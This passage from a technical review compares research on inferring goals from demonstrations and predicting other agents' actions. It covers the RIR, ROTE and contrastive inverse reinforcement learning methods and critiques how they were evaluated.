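Even a correct program often failed to produce a workable plan. Assuming the fourth task's wrong program never succeeded, the three correct programs worked in about 56% of scenes after one demonstration and 76% after three. Zandonati and colleagues attribute the failures to difficult starting scenes, and the improvement to details such as better filters for choosing objects. But if better filters changed the behaviour, some programs judged correct after one demonstration were probably not fully equivalent to the true goal.

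The paper gives no overall rate of physical success. In one task, sorting blocks into bowls and another container, when a good plan failed, the cause was usually a missed grasp or a dropped block. The arm carries out its whole plan without checking the result of each step, so it can't detect that a block has fallen and pick it up again.

RIR also needs demonstrations that succeed. If someone holds a mug over a coaster, changes their mind and puts it elsewhere, "mug on the coaster" gets a probability of zero. If they put the mug in the wrong place first and then move it to the coaster, the goal remains possible.

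### Predicting an agent in a new layout

ROTE's tests measure whether its programs predict what another agent will do. Jha and colleagues wrote ten scripts for agents in a 10-by-10 grid with walls and coloured blocks. Some scripts made the agent follow a simple patrol, and others made it find the shortest path to a block and carry the block to a corner. Given 20 steps of an agent's behaviour, ROTE predicted the agent's next ten actions without being shown any of them.

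They also tested ROTE on human players and in a household simulator, where it predicted which tool a language-model agent would use next. The table compares ROTE with asking a language model directly and with AutoToM, which uses a language model for inverse planning. Each figure is the method's best result across three language models.

| Test | ROTE | Asking directly | AutoToM | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
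| Scripted agents, next ten actions | 52% | 34% | 20% | 17% |
| Human players, next ten actions | 33% | 18% | 16% | 17% |
| Household simulator, next tool | 54% | 33% | 5% | 5% |

ROTE had an advantage in this comparison because Jha and colleagues ran up to four versions of it with each language model. Its lead is still large compared with the standard errors, which are at most five points for these figures. It also beat behaviour cloning in all three tests.

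The baselines were rather weak. On human players, neither of the other language-model methods did better than random guessing. AutoToM scored zero in every test with two of the three models, which suggests that these models could not run the method properly. All three models were small, with 8 or 16 billion parameters, so the results are poor evidence of how well inverse planning could work with a stronger model.

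An accuracy of 52% over ten steps is better than it sounds, because mistakes can accumulate. If a program predicts each action correctly 90% of the time, but every prediction after its first mistake is wrong, its average over ten steps is only 59%. Predicting actions can also be difficult even when the goal is known. An agent that has to go three squares right and three squares down has 20 shortest paths, and its destination doesn't determine which one it will take.

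High accuracy can be just as misleading if it comes merely from repetition in an agent's behavior. Jha and colleagues checked ROTE for this and found a correlation of 0.303 between its accuracy and how often an agent returned to the same state. This is a moderate correlation, though they call it "extremely low". The correlation with repeated actions was weaker, at 0.064.

In the household simulator, ROTE had to predict only the type of tool, such as "pick", not the object it would act on. One published program chooses the "explore" tool whenever it is available. If that tool is always available, the program never predicts anything else. It could still do fairly well in a house where the agent mostly explores.

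The transfer test used scripted agents. After observing an agent for 20 steps, ROTE predicted the agent's next ten actions in a different environment, using the same programs without updating their weights. Accuracy fell but remained higher than every baseline's (p < 0.001). ROTE did not need to use the language model again because it had already written the programs.

Part of the drop probably comes from ambiguity that was not apparent in the first environment. For example, the wall-following agent and the one that avoids coloured blocks behave differently only when there is a block on their circuit. With its usual updating, ROTE would quickly shift weight to the program that predicted the detour, so fixing the weights made the test harder than normal use.

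### How ROTE compares with people

For the human recordings, ten people acted out the same ten scripts from a description, without seeing the code. Their behaviour was noisier than the scripted agents', but the researchers had still chosen their goals. The drop from 52% to 33% therefore comes from a mild test of how well ROTE predicts people, and someone pursuing their own goals might be harder to predict.

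Jha and colleagues then asked 25 other people to predict the players' next five actions. They report that ROTE reached human-level accuracy. In a similar comparison on scripted agents, they found no statistically significant difference between ROTE and people (p = 0.31 for the next action and 0.17 for longer predictions). A small study can miss a real difference, so this doesn't establish that the two are equally good. But the people had an easier task, because they saw three earlier recordings of the same agent and predicted five steps, while ROTE saw only the current recording and predicted ten.

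The averages also hide clear differences between tasks. ROTE was better than people at predicting repetitive movements, such as going up until the way is blocked and then down, but people were much better at predicting a player who patrolled clockwise or moved blocks to a corner. Moving blocks is closer to what a helper needs to recognise, because another agent could do part of the job.

### New goals in a familiar place

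Wantlin and colleagues study the opposite kind of transfer, in which the agent knows the environment well but has never seen the task. They abbreviate their method, contrastive inverse reinforcement learning, to CIRL, which is also the abbreviation for a different method, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

The agent prepares in a simulator, without demonstrations or rewards:

1. It looks through the states it has reached so far and chooses a rarely visited one as its next goal.
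2. It practises reaching that goal. A contrastive network learns to tell the states that tend to follow an action from states that belong to other attempts, which shows the agent which actions lead towards the goal.
3. A second network receives recordings of these attempts and learns to infer the goal from the movements. The agent chose each goal itself, so the recordings come with correct labels.

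After that, the agent watches one demonstration, infers the goal and goes there without further training. The inference approximates

$$p(g \mid \text{demonstration}) \;\propto\; p(g)\, \exp\Big(\sum_t r_g(s_t, a_t) - \log Z_g\Big)$$

where $r_g$ is the reward for goal $g$ and $Z_g$ is the partition function, which is larger for goals that are easier to reach. The second network never has to calculate $Z_g$, because its training recordings already show how attempts at easy and difficult goals differ.

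Wantlin and colleagues give an example that works like a sticky door. Someone outside can wait or push, and each push opens the door with probability 1/2. Once inside, they stay there. A person who keeps pushing clearly wants to get in. But if we infer goals from where people spend their time, and give later steps less weight, we can conclude that this person wants to be outside.

The method makes this mistake when the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 2/3, which is lower than most systems use. With a stickier door, it also happens at more typical values. If each push opens the door with probability $p$, the mistake occurs whenever $\gamma < 1/(1+p)$, so a door that opens once in 100 pushes causes it even at $\gamma = 0.99$.

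In the main tests, a trained expert demonstrated how to reach 2,000 different goals in each environment. The tasks included steering a four-legged robot and pushing an object with an arm. The method earned a larger share of the expert's reward than earlier methods that also prepare without demonstrations. One of those earlier methods did worse even after training on the expert's own recordings.

With a simple reaching arm, an agent that chose its own practice goals imitated almost perfectly. With the four-legged robot and the pushing arm, it did worse than an agent that practised on the same kinds of goals as the test. In the larger mazes, the agent that chose its own goals did better, perhaps because rarely visited places gave it intermediate steps towards distant ones.

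These goals were fairly easy to infer. In the three robot environments, the expert could reach its goal and stay there, so the last state of the demonstration usually revealed the goal. Wantlin and colleagues acknowledge that this would not work for throwing a ball to a certain height, where the important moment comes before the last state. The method would also have trouble with "cabinet, then door" unless the state recorded whether the person had passed the cabinet, because someone who went straight to the door would otherwise end in the same state.

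The demonstrations came from simulated experts in the environments where the agent had practised. A person has a different body and habits, and a real robot can't practise for millions of steps in someone's kitchen. Wantlin and colleagues leave tests with people and in safety-critical settings to future work.

### When the vocabulary contains the answer

The researchers in all three projects knew the test goals when they designed the language for expressing goals. This makes transfer easier, because the learner doesn't have to discover which features of a scene matter.

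In the tabletop tests, RIR's language already included names for regions such as the top, the left and the corners, and every task used these regions. For the real arm, Zandonati and colleagues supplied two examples of constraints on how to hold an object when dropping or placing it, such as keeping a fork's prongs up. The system could also write its own constraints, but the researchers don't report how often it did, or whether any of the three successes needed one.

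ROTE instructed the language model to write the program as a finite-state machine, and the ten scripted agents were finite-state machines too. Looser instructions worked better in the household simulator, where the agents did not follow a script. With ROTE's main language model, accuracy there was 54% when a finite-state machine was only suggested and 44% when it was required.

Wantlin and colleagues had to extend their vocabulary for describing goals for three tasks in which a four-legged robot ran forward, jumped or flipped over. No single position describes running, so they added the speed and rotation of the robot's body to the possible goals. With this extension, their method imitated the expert better than the alternatives. This is evidence that a short description of a goal can replace a complicated reward function, but a person had to work out what the description needed to include.

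A stricter test would fix the language first and then have other people choose the goals. The bedroom games that Davidson and colleagues collected would be suitable, since the participants made up their own rules. The language would probably be unable to express some of those games, and the share it couldn't express would be a useful result.

### A new partner

None of the three projects tested whether an inferred goal helps a robot work with someone new. RIR's arm works alone, and ROTE's human players were alone in the grid.

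The closest evidence comes from Villin and Dimitrakakis's simulated kitchen, where an artificial partner replaced one of three chefs. The partner was new to the kitchen but already had recordings of the chef it was helping.

Researchers could test unfamiliar pairs with fairly few participants. Six people can form 15 pairs, so researchers could record three pairs and test on the other 12. For each new pair, they could replace one person with a robot that has inferred that person's goals, then compare the result with what the two people achieve together.

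Testing in new layouts cannot replace testing with partners who behave differently. The robot that learned the wrong payoffs from two stag hunters would do well in any new forest as long as its partner also hunted stag, so its error would show only with a partner who went for the hare.
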